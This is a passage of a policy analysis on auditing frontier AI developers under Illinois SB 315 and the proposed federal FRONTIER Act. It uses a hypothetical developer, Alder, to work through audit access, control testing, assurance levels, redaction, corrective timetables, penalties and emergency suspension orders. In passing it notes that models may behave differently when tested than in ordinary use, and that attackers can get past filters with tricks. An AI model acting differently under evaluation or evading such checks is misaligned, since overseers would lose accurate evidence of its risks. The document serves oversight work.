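- confirming the developer's own work by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning
- looking for problems the developer missed by using different methods
- adding expertise or staff that the developer lacks

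The Forum sees these assessments as a supplement to internal work, for developers to use "where appropriate". It wants assessors to receive only the information they need, and only after showing that they can protect it. It also says that few organisations can do this work both rigorously and securely. Repeating tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and may expose company secrets. Reviewing documents is easier, but the documents describe how safeguards should work and may not reflect how they perform.

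The security concern is legitimate. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 arose through third parties. If an auditor stored Alder's security plans carelessly, someone could use them to steal a model.

Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that assess AI developers, reply that auditors can have deep access without carrying secrets away. They suggest using secure rooms on the company's premises and monitored devices, and splitting sensitive material among members of the audit team. They also point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers.

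New software may also help by protecting the secrets of both the developer and the evaluator during a test. The evaluator needs this protection because a developer that saw the test questions could train its model to pass them. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has tried out such software with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

The two sides agree on much of this but disagree about who decides what the auditor needs. If Alder applies the Forum's "minimum" standard itself, it can withhold the most embarrassing records from Heron. The auditor should decide what it needs to see, and the developer should have more say over how the auditor sees it. The Forum's report does not cover regulatory compliance assessments, so its members might accept this arrangement in a legally required audit.

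Brundage and colleagues recommend that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, which is called drawing an adverse inference. Without such a rule, Alder might do better by withholding a damaging log than by handing it over.

### Interviewing staff

Interviews can reveal things that nobody wrote down, such as who really decides on a release and what happens when a test would delay one. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. An auditor can compare these sources with one another.

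Heron should choose whom to interview and include the junior staff who ran the tests. It should ask "What did you do with model B between the test and the release?" rather than "Did you follow the framework?", because people can easily just say yes to the second question. The answers are more useful if Heron asks three people separately and compares what they say with the logs.

This step fails when staff withhold what they know. Homewood and colleagues list several reasons they might, including fear of retaliation, high pay they do not want to lose, and confidentiality agreements. Alder's staff may also own shares that would lose value if a release were late. Heron should meet staff without their managers and offer an anonymous way to report problems. Alder should tell staff in writing that their confidentiality agreements do not stop them from answering.

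Even honest staff can give weak evidence if the questions are poor. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which asked, among other things, whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems:

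- The lowest answer that employees could choose was a chance below 50% within three months, so the answers could not distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 49%.
- The survey's wording may have nudged employees to play down what the model could do.
- Five employees first gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but warned that such follow-ups could push people towards reassuring answers.
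- Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, though one of them had never directly answered the question.

METR found the miscounted answer because Anthropic shared details of the follow-ups. An outsider who read only the published summary would have seen 16 employees in agreement.

### Testing the controls

A written rule may have no effect, so Heron has to test whether Alder's controls work. Suppose that under Alder's framework, nobody can release a model without a safety manager's approval. With Alder's consent, Heron could try to release a harmless dummy model without approval and see whether the release system blocks the attempt. Heron could also announce a mock incident at 2 a.m. and measure how long the on-call engineer takes to alert the right people.

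These tests are good evidence of whether a control works when Heron runs them, but Alder may have repaired a broken control the week before the auditors arrived. Heron should therefore also check records from the whole year. If 12 of the 150 decisions in its sample have no approval on file, the control did not work reliably, even if it stopped the dummy model.

A control can also work in one place and be missing in another. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports such a gap. An auditor who tested the filters only on the public product could have recorded a pass. Heron should list every route people or software can use to reach Alder's models, and test each filter on each route where the framework requires it.

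### Testing the model

As the compliance auditor, Heron has two reasons to test the models. It needs to confirm that Alder's recorded results are genuine, and that the model in use is the one Alder tested. It doesn't have to decide whether Alder's tests are good enough.

To check the results, Heron can repeat some of Alder's tests, starting with any that came out close to a limit. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeat tests often turn up small but important problems, such as scoring errors or results that change when the tester rewords a question. The results are unlikely to match exactly, because a model can answer the same question differently each time, so Heron and Alder should agree beforehand how large a difference would need explaining.

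To check whether the released version is the one that was tested, Heron can compare digital fingerprints of the model's weights from the days of the test and the release. For model B, they would differ. The fingerprints would not reveal a change in filters, instructions or connected tools, so Heron also needs dated records of those. If Alder argues that the two extra weeks of training made no difference, Heron can run the test again on the released version. A similar score would make the breach less serious, but would not show that Alder kept its promise.

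#### What a clean result means

Suppose Alder promises in its framework to run a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. Heron sends 300 such requests, and the filter blocks them all. If the filter failed 1% of the time, the probability that it would block all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. So Heron can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

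If there were a million uses a day and every one were a request like Heron's, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. If only one use in 10,000 were such a request, there would be 100 of them a day and about one failure, which is still a lot when a failure means giving help with a weapon. To show with the same confidence that the filter fails less than once in a million requests, Heron would need about three million tests without a failure.

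These figures also assume that the tests are independent, which they seldom are, because testers often write one request and then reword it. If Heron's 300 requests were 30 ideas, each worded ten ways, and the filter treated all versions of an idea alike, Heron would have learned only as much as from 30 tests, and the failure rate could be nearly 10%.

Test requests are also rarely representative of real ones. Heron's staff write requests based on attacks they know about, perhaps all in English. A determined attacker keeps trying until something works, then shares it with others, so one weakness that Heron missed could cause thousands of failures. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that people may discover the most dangerous attacks only after release. Models may also behave differently when tested than in ordinary use.

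Heron should report how many tests it ran, how it chose them and the highest failure rate the results don't rule out, because a finding of no failures could come from 30 tests or three million.

### Weighing the evidence and forming an opinion

By late February, Heron will have conflicting evidence. A manager might remember that staff retested model B before release, while Alder's logs contain no such test and its computing records rule one out. Heron should trust the records, because two systems recorded the events at the time and the manager is recalling them a year later.

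Heron should then show Alder the draft findings, so Alder can correct factual errors or supply something Heron missed. Brundage and colleagues recommend recording the company's objections and how the auditor dealt with them. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether a finding changed because of new evidence or because the company complained.

Under both SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act, the auditor has to assess whether the developer "substantially complied", but neither defines the phrase. Suppose Heron found three breaches in its random sample of 150. Its best estimate would be that 40 of Alder's 2,000 decisions (2%) broke the rules, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 115. The kind of breach also matters more than the number, since one missing weapons test is more serious than 40 late signatures on minor updates.

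Financial auditors have standard forms of opinion that Heron could borrow:

- **Unqualified:** the company complied.
- **Qualified:** it complied, except in the respects the auditor lists.
- **Adverse:** it did not comply.
- **Disclaimer:** the auditor could not get enough evidence to say.

Two of Alder's three main releases had a problem with the weapons test. If the framework counts model B as new after its extra training, Heron should give an adverse opinion on Alder's testing promise. It could still give an unqualified opinion on incident reporting, for example, and a single verdict on the whole framework would hide that difference.

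METR's review of Anthropic's survey is a useful precedent, even though it assessed an argument about risk rather than compliance. METR gave separate ratings for the reasoning, the information provided and its own agreement with the conclusion. It agreed that the risk was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. METR based its view partly on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating dangerous research. A compliance auditor may need to say that a developer probably kept a promise but could not prove it.

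The review took about seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April 2026. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details.

### AI Assurance Levels

An opinion from a three-week audit deserves less confidence than one from a year-long audit, even if the wording is the same. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. "White-box" access lets the auditor examine a model's weights and inner workings, and "gray-box" access lets it examine some of them.

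| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Sending questions to several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents and the company's written statements | Limited: no glaring problems in what the auditor saw | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Gray-box access, samples of training and test logs, computing records, internal decisions and staff interviews | Moderate: the conclusion rests mostly on direct evidence | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
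| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | High: the conclusion is very likely to be true | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and inspections at short notice | Very high: the conclusion should hold even if the company tries to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

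A high level does not mean that a developer is safe. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that its safeguards are terrible.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. Access has since improved. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for giving it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than outside evaluators had received before.

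At AAL-1, Heron would probably accept Alder's statement that it had tested model B, and miss the extra training. At AAL-2, Heron would compare the tested and released versions and find it. Suppose Alder had also secretly trained a model D and used it only inside the company. Heron could easily miss that at AAL-2, but at AAL-3 it would have a good chance of noticing the computing power that model D used.

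The levels are a proposal, and Brundage and colleagues do not estimate how often an audit at each level would reach a wrong conclusion. The levels also combine how much of a company an auditor examines with how closely it looks, so a single level cannot describe an audit that examined cybersecurity in depth and nothing else. A regulator could still use the levels to set a minimum, though neither SB 315 nor the FRONTIER Act does. AAL-2 seems the right minimum for a compliance audit, because an auditor that mostly relies on the developer's statements cannot tell whether the developer kept its promises.

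## Reporting the findings and requiring corrective measures

Heron has found that Alder released model C before testing whether it could help someone build a weapon. Under Illinois SB 315, Alder must publish that finding, but the Act gives nobody the power to make Alder change the process that allowed the release.

### What the report should contain

SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, list nearly identical contents for a compliance audit report. The FRONTIER Act has a longer list for the adequacy assessments that IVOs would write.

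| | Compliance audit report (SB 315 and FRONTIER Act) | IVO's assessment report (FRONTIER Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and period | Not expressly required | Required |
| Methods and material reviewed | Required | Required |
| Limits on access | Not expressly required | Required |
| Main finding | Whether the developer substantially complied | Whether its safeguards are adequate |
| Problems | Material deviations and the reasons for them | Any failure, deficiency or material weakness |
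| Advice | How to improve compliance | Corrective measures needed to make the safeguards adequate |
| What the signature certifies | The results | That the report is accurate and omits nothing material, and that the IVO was qualified, free of conflicts and followed the rules |

The regulator should require compliance auditors to describe the audit's scope on the first page of the report, not under "methodology". Someone who reads that Alder "substantially complied" needs to know whether Heron looked at the models that only Alder's staff use.

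The word "material" also allows omissions. Forty late signatures might each be too minor to report, but together they would suggest that managers approve releases without reading anything. Heron should therefore list the minor deviations in an annex.

A useful finding identifies the rule, the evidence, the company's explanation, the seriousness of the breach and the correction. For model C, Heron might write:

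> Alder's framework requires a weapons test before every release. Alder released model C on 3 May 2028 and tested it on 7 May. These dates match in the release log and the test log. Alder explains that managers brought the launch forward by a week and did not tell the testers. The score was below Alder's limit, so the delay probably did no harm, but Alder could have released a dangerous model through the same process. By 1 June 2029, Alder should make its release system reject any model without a test result on file.

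The regulator can check those dates, and next year's auditor can check whether the system now rejects untested models. Neither could check compliance with a recommendation like "Alder should strengthen its release governance."

### Who reads it first

Under Illinois's SB 315, Heron gives its report only to Alder. Alder then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's Attorney General and emergency management agency. If those officials ask to see Heron's report, Alder can still redact it. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to hold some, but it includes no procedure for obtaining them.

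The 30 days start when Alder receives the report, so Alder could delay publication by asking for one more draft. A deadline for finishing the audit would prevent this.

An IVO would instead send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. Officials could also ask for the unredacted report and its supporting material. For compliance audits, the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives contradicts itself. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General only a redacted report, even on request, but another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Congress should delete the first clause.

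Developers have reason to want the report first, so that they can correct mistakes and remove secrets before it is submitted. Heron has already given Alder a chance to correct mistakes by showing it the draft findings. Protecting secrets is the more serious concern, because an office that held full reports on every frontier developer would be an obvious target for spies. The bill would require the Under Secretary to set up a secure way to submit IVO reports, and officials could read the most sensitive annexes on the developer's premises.

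On balance, both kinds of report should go to the regulator and the company on the same day. An official who reads about model C on day 0 can ask that day whether any other untested models are in use. Under SB 315, the official might wait a month for the report and then receive it with the important parts redacted.

The company also writes the public summary, which is all that most people will read. SB 315 bans materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework, so Alder could not safely summarize an adverse opinion as a success. The bill also bans false statements in reports on new models and in a developer's follow-up reports to the Under Secretary, but it does not expressly cover these summaries. Having the auditor write them would be simpler.

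### What the public may not see

Both measures allow redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The bill also allows redactions to protect the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", which is much too broad because a safety audit is mostly about those mechanisms.

Suppose a report on Alder contains these three sentences:

- Alder's filter blocked 288 of 300 dangerous requests.
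- All 12 failures used a code that Annex 2 explains.
- Alder knew about the weakness for five weeks before it acted.

Alder should redact Annex 2 because publishing it would show people how to get past the filter. The first and third sentences are embarrassing but would not help an attacker much, and the public needs them to judge Alder. Yet all three sentences describe a risk-prevention mechanism.

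The bill would limit redactions in IVO reports to what is "reasonably necessary" and require the developer to describe and justify them. The Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could request a review if a redaction seemed too broad. The Under Secretary would then have 30 days to decide, and could read the full text in private. If Alder published its report on day 30 and a state attorney general objected on day 40, the decision would come by day 70.

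The bill does not specify what happens after a decision against the developer, but excessive redaction would probably breach the duty to publish, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Journalists and outside researchers could not request a review, and neither could the IVO, which knows what the developer redacted.

This review would not cover compliance audits. SB 315 does not provide for any review. The Illinois Attorney General could sue Alder for failing to publish a compliant document, but might have to start the case before seeing the hidden text.

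A regulator could avoid many of these disputes by listing what a developer may never redact: the auditor's opinion, the number and dates of breaches, any limits on the auditor's access, and whether the developer has made each correction. These facts seldom reveal how to defeat a safeguard. The auditor should also be able to attach a public note objecting to a redaction.

### The federal calendar

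The FRONTIER Act sets a timetable for responding to an IVO's report but none for responding to a compliance audit. An IVO could still raise the problem with model C by finding that Alder's safeguards are inadequate because staff can release a model without testing it.

Suppose the bill has become law and Plover, Alder's IVO, recommends that Alder put a stronger filter on model C, retest every model it released in the past year, and make its release system reject untested models.

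| Day | What the bill requires | What happens at Alder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary | Plover reports the weakness and recommends the three corrections |
| By 14 | The developer tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do | Alder has installed the filter and will retest the models. It refuses to change the release system, because that could delay urgent security fixes, and offers a checklist instead |
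| By 21 | The IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether this is adequate | Plover accepts the filter and the retests. It rejects the checklist, because staff already had one when they released model C |
| By 30 | The developer reports to the Under Secretary, including the IVO's opinion, and publishes the redacted assessment | Alder reports that it and Plover disagree |

The bill requires nothing more until Plover's next regular report, which could be five months away.

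Plover sends its opinion only to Alder, so the Under Secretary might not learn for another nine days that Plover had rejected the checklist. The public might never find out, because Alder has to publish the original assessment but not the later opinion. Congress should require the IVO to send the opinion directly to the Under Secretary and the developer to publish it.

The timetable also covers only plans. By day 21, Plover is judging the action Alder "intends to take", but Alder doesn't have to say when it will finish. Each correction should have its own completion date, since Alder could install a filter in a week but might need two months to rebuild its release system.

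#### New risks between reports

A faster timetable applies when an IVO learns something that undermines an earlier report, for example if Plover concludes on day 50 that a new trick defeats Alder's stronger filter 30% of the time.

1. By day 57, Plover sends a supplemental report to Alder and the Under Secretary. It has to assess whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophic risk, in which case it must also refer the matter for a possible emergency order.
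2. Within seven days of receiving the report, Alder describes its response to Plover.
3. Within another seven days, Plover gives its opinion on that response.
4. Within 21 days of receiving the report, Alder sends the Under Secretary its response and Plover's opinion.

If everyone used all the time allowed, the Under Secretary would receive Alder's response on day 78. In the earlier example, people made 100 dangerous requests a day. If they all used the new trick, about 840 requests would get past the filter between day 50 and day 78. Alder could repair the filter much sooner, and probably would if the trick became public, but the timetable does not require it to.

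The first seven days also start only when Plover reaches a conclusion, so an IVO could investigate for three weeks and still report on time. The Under Secretary could require IVOs to send an early warning within 48 hours of finding credible evidence, and the full report later.

The bill does not require developers to publish supplemental reports. Attackers could learn about an open weakness from a report published immediately, but that is no reason to withhold the report once the developer has fixed the weakness. A delay of 30 days after the repair would be enough in most cases.

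#### Checking that the correction works

The Under Secretary could use an extra assessment to check whether a developer had carried out the recommended measures. This is one of the most useful powers in the bill, because a company can easily announce a correction that does not work.

Suppose Alder gives in and changes its release system on day 60. Plover will learn very little by examining only the next 20 releases. If 2% of releases broke the rules before the change and the new system did nothing, there would still be a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of finding no breach in those 20. Plover should instead try to release several harmless dummy models that have no test results. If any gets through, the correction has failed.

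Compliance audits have no such follow-up, so Heron's recommendation from March 2029 might go unchecked until the next yearly audit in early 2030, and neither measure requires the auditor to check it then. The regulator should require every report to begin with the previous year's findings and whether the developer has corrected each one. Employees could report problems sooner, and SB 315 protects staff who work on the risk of safety incidents if they reasonably believe their employer has broken the Act and tell the state.

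### Can anyone compel the correction?

The bill penalizes a very large developer for failing to hire an IVO, denying the IVO access, missing a response or publication deadline, or making a material misrepresentation to the Under Secretary. It sets no penalty for failing to carry out a recommended correction. Alder could therefore face a penalty of up to $6 million for sending its day-14 response six days late, but no penalty for refusing the most important correction in a response sent on time.

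A government lawyer could argue that the developer must describe what it will do "to implement" the recommendations, so a flat refusal is not a valid response. But Alder could avoid that argument by offering its checklist. Alder could also promise the full correction and later change its mind. That would be a misrepresentation only if the promise was false when Alder made it. Plover would then have to report that the promise no longer held, but Alder would still not have to keep it.

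The omission may be accidental. The bill's section on IVOs refers to "corrective action obligations" but never obliges a developer to correct anything. Elsewhere the bill protects an IVO's licence when a model remains unsafe because the developer ignored sound recommendations, so the drafters foresaw that developers might refuse.

#### Breaking a promise and lacking one

The government would have much more power over a developer that broke its own framework. The bill requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, and the Attorney General could seek both a daily penalty and a court order. A court could therefore order Alder to test models before release, as Alder promised. It probably could not order Alder to rebuild its release system, because Alder never promised to do that.

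This gives developers another reason to promise less. After a bad audit, Alder could publish a justification and change its framework to require a test within 14 days *after* release. The next late test would then comply, and a court would have no promise to enforce.

The Under Secretary might be able to prevent this by regulation. The bill calls for minimum requirements for frameworks, and the section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) confirms that developers' frameworks would have to meet them. One requirement could be that the developer promise to carry out an IVO's corrections by the agreed date unless the Under Secretary accepted an alternative. A developer that broke this promise would then face the daily penalty. The bill also calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but those words appear among the rules for IVOs,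 so a court might read them as covering only corrections by an IVO.

Congress could add a duty to carry out corrections to the bill in one sentence. Committee members were already considering changes in August, when Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a September markup. Subramanyam, one of six sponsors listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), sought new language on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, it will lapse, and the sponsors could add the duty when they reintroduce it.

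### What Illinois can do after a bad audit

SB 315 sets no timetable for correcting problems found in an audit. Heron must recommend improvements, but Alder does not have to reply to them, adopt them or explain why it has not adopted them. The Act requires state officials to review reports of critical safety incidents, but it does not require them to review audit reports.

The Attorney General can sue if the audit reveals a breach of the framework. The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Act does not mention court orders to correct the problem, though it leaves remedies under other laws intact.

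The table compares the largest penalties for Alder under the two measures, assuming that both applied throughout 2028 and 2029. It also treats model B's missing retest as a breach that lasted from the model's release on 10 March 2028 until Heron reported on 1 March 2029.

| | SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Model B: no retest for 356 days | $1 million | $356 million |
| Model C: test four days late | $3 million, as a second violation | $4 million |
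| Refusing to change the release system | No penalty | No penalty |

The maximum penalty under SB 315 depends on the number of violations rather than the number of days, as in the bill, so a short second breach can have a higher maximum than a first one that lasted a year. It is also unclear how a court would count violations. If Heron proved that 40 release decisions broke the framework, the maximum would be $118 million if the court treated each decision as a separate violation, or $1 million if it treated them all as one.

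Alder takes in $12 billion in revenue a year, or $1 million about every 44 minutes. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, Attorney General Kwame Raoul conceded at the signing ceremony that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" and called it a beginning.

### A ladder of consequences

A regulator that can only send a letter or shut a model down will usually send a letter. It needs several steps in between, and developers should know in advance what leads from one to the next. For Alder's release system, the steps could be:

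1. **A deadline.** Alder agrees to make the correction by day 60, and the regulator records the date.
2. **Publicity.** If Alder misses the date, the regulator announces it on day 61.
3. **A binding order.** After hearing from Alder and Plover, the regulator orders the correction by day 90.
4. **Daily fines.** They start on day 91 and rise every month.
5. **A restriction.** If the system still accepts untested models on day 150, Alder may not release new ones. Customers can keep using the existing ones.
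6. **Suspension.** The regulator stops a model that is already in use, which the bill would allow only for an imminent catastrophic risk.

The regulator should be able to skip enforcement steps when the danger is greater. It should also stop escalating once the developer makes the correction, or the developer would gain nothing by making it.

The July text leaves large gaps between enforcement steps. The IVO can recommend a deadline, but nobody has to announce that the developer missed it. Fines apply to late paperwork and violations of frameworks, and there is no step between those fines and an emergency order. Both measures will require large developers to file a yearly disclosure statement before they operate a frontier model. This statement could serve as the basis for a restriction, but neither measure lets officials reject it because of an uncorrected audit finding.

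#### How large a fine?

The fine for refusing a correction has to cost the company more than making it. Suppose the new release system would delay each of Alder's three main annual releases by 10 days, and each day of delay would cost $5 million in profit. Without a fine, Alder would save $150 million a year by refusing to adopt the system.

The Illinois penalty would not change that decision. A fine of $1 million a day would come to $365 million a year, but Alder would also consider how likely it was to have to pay. If it expected a 30% chance that the Attorney General would sue and win, the expected fine would be about $110 million, and refusing would still be cheaper. Complying would be cheaper only if the chance exceeded 41%. In Gujarat, too, the plants that cut their pollution after honest audits were mostly those the regulator was most likely to punish.

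A flat daily fine also affects companies very unequally. For Alder, $1 million is about 3% of a day's revenue. For Birch, the young laboratory with $60 million in yearly sales, it is six days' revenue. But a fine based only on revenue would be too small for Birch, which spends billions on AI and could treat 3% of its sales as a minor expense. The regulator could set the fine as a share of revenue or AI spending, whichever is higher.

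#### Arguments over binding orders

The main argument for binding orders is that fines and court orders under the current measures depend on what the developer promised. A developer with a detailed framework can end up in court for missing one step, while a rival with a vague framework can ignore an IVO's most urgent recommendation. A binding order would apply the same minimum to both.

Canada's lapsed AI bill would have let a minister order a company to act on an audit's findings. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request measures from developers of general-purpose models, including steps to reduce a serious systemic risk. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers that don't comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alder, the maximum would be $360 million. If a developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission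 can make them legally binding, which may get a quicker result than an order the developer fights.

An IVO should recommend corrective measures, and a public official should decide whether to require them, because the IVO may be wrong. It might demand a filter that blocks thousands of legitimate researchers and does little to stop attackers. The developer knows its own systems better, and if it has to follow the IVO's instructions, it can blame the IVO when something goes wrong. Making the recommendations automatically binding would also raise a constitutional problem in the United States, where courts limit how far Congress can give private bodies the power to regulate.

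Another objection is that orders would lock in today's methods. Policy Gradients praises the bill for staying flexible instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. An order could keep that flexibility by specifying only the required result, as an IVO's recommendations should.

Binding orders could also make IVOs more timid. If every serious finding might lead to an order and a lawsuit, Plover might call a weakness "minor" to keep its client happy. This risk remains as long as developers choose their IVOs, which is another reason to take that choice away from them. But an IVO may also not bother to argue for recommendations that have no consequences.

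A workable compromise is to let the developer object before a recommendation becomes an order. Alder would have until day 14 to accept Plover's correction or propose something equally effective. If Plover rejected the proposal on day 21, the Under Secretary would have until day 35 to decide, and a court could then hear a quick appeal. Alder has a fair point about urgent security fixes. The Under Secretary could order a release system that rejects untested models but lets two senior managers override it in an emergency, provided they record their reasons and test the model within 24 hours.

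## Suspending a system that poses imminent risk

An emergency order immediately suspends or restricts a system that poses imminent risk. It is the last in a series of escalating consequences, but a regulator may have to skip the earlier steps because the ordinary timetable for corrections can leave a dangerous weakness unfixed for weeks. Illinois SB 315 does not include this power, though the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, would create it.

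### The federal procedure

Suppose that Plover, Alder's IVO, discovers a trick that makes model C give novices working instructions for a dangerous virus. Under section 8 of the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the case would go through these steps:

1. Once Plover determines that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.
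2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Alder normally gets notice first, with a chance to fix the problem and be heard. If the risk is too imminent for that, the Secretary explains why in writing, serves the explanation with the order and gives Alder a chance to fix the problem afterwards.
3. Alder has 10 days from service to apply for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
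4. The Secretary can issue a final order, which needs a written finding with facts and reasons and lapses after 90 days.
5. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time. Each renewal needs a new finding, based on the facts at that date.
6. The Secretary must lift an order once Alder meets the criteria stated in it, or once the risk has passed. If Alder applies for this, it gets an answer within 14 days.

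The bill has no deadline for the Secretary to act on a referral, so Plover's warning could go unanswered for a month. It also requires referrals only from IVOs. Birch, the smaller laboratory in the earlier example, would have a compliance auditor but no IVO, so nobody would have to warn the Secretary about a dangerous model there. The Secretary could still issue an order, because section 8 covers every frontier developer, but would have to learn of the danger some other way. Congress should extend the 72-hour duty to compliance auditors and require the Secretary to answer each referral within another 72 hours.

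#### Working out the dates

A provisional order lapses 45 days after service or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force.

| | Alder applies on the last day | Alder applies at once | The Secretary decides late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary serves the provisional order | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Alder applies for a hearing | Day 10 | Day 1 | Day 10 |
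| Secretary decides | Day 40 | Day 15 | Day 46 |
| Provisional order lapses | Day 45 | Day 22 | Day 45 |
| Time left to issue a final order | 5 days | 7 days | None |

In the first case, officials have five days after the hearing decision to complete the written finding. If the department has published methods for judging such risks, they must also complete a technical assessment using those methods. They should start both on day 0. Unfortunately, the rule also means that a department that publishes no methods never has to prepare an assessment.

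In the third case, model C returns on day 45 even if it is as dangerous as before, because the Secretary missed a deadline. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different. This rule stops officials from issuing one provisional order after another without making a finding, but the public bears the risk of their delay. Congress could let a court extend a provisional order once, for 10 days.

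If the Secretary issued the final order on day 45, it would lapse on day 135. One full renewal would extend it to day 225.

#### Courts and penalties

No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. After that, only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could hear the case. It would have to set a schedule within 10 days, and the order would stay in force unless the court decided otherwise. The court could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

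A Secretary could therefore suspend a model in the week of its launch, let the order lapse on day 45 and never have to defend it in court. The hearing is a weak substitute for court review because the Secretary chooses the hearing officer. Congressional committees would get a copy of a provisional order within three days, but the Secretary has to publish only final orders, so the public might not see the reasons. A quick court review in the second week would prevent the worst abuses without delaying the order.

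The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day, about twice the $5 million in profit that Alder loses each day without a new model. A person who willfully broke an order, or directed someone else to, could go to prison for up to 10 years.

### Asking a court first

Under the FRONTIER Act, as under Canada's lapsed bill, an official can stop a model before the case is argued. Under the draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026, as Stanciuc describes it, the Commerce Department would first have to win an order from a federal judge to block a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one.

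The two measures have similar thresholds for harm. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The measures differ more in how hard it would be for the government to block a model. Under Anthropic's draft, Hashim reports, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

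Suppose the department needed four days to write its petition about model C and the court took 10 days to rule. In the earlier example, people made 100 dangerous requests a day and a trick got 30 of them past the filter. At that rate, 420 requests would succeed over the 14 days, and an agency-first order on day 0 would prevent them. But if the department was wrong and the court would have refused the order, acting first would have cost Alder $70 million by day 14.

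Anthony Cimino of Anthropic defends the draft by comparing it with how courts handle urgent dangers at work, and says the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz replies that workplace accidents are an ordinary danger, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He also points out that under workplace safety law, a court can issue a restraining order without notice to the employer. Such an order takes effect before the employer can contest it, but lasts at most five days.

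Anthropic's position has shifted. In June 2026 it wanted governments to be able to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. That test does not require the risk to be imminent. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company also asked for rules that prevent government overreach, and the October draft gave that concern much more weight.

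The same dispute has held up a Senate bill on catastrophic risks. Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing it. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to…*, citing Punchbowl, Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power, and the agreement went on hold.

A short agency order followed by a fast court decision seems better than either design. The Secretary could suspend a model for seven days on a preliminary determination, and only a court could extend the order. The court would have to weigh the harm from acting against the harm from waiting. In a week, a judge could find out whether the claim of danger rested on a replicated test or a single phone call, but would not settle the science.

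### The European sequence

The EU AI Act is law, and its procedure for dangerous AI systems starts with an evaluation. For most systems, a national market surveillance authority, the body that checks products already on sale, goes through these steps:

1. If it has good reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
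2. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. The company normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before the order, unless the matter is too urgent.
3. If the company fails to act, the authority restricts the system or removes it from the national market.
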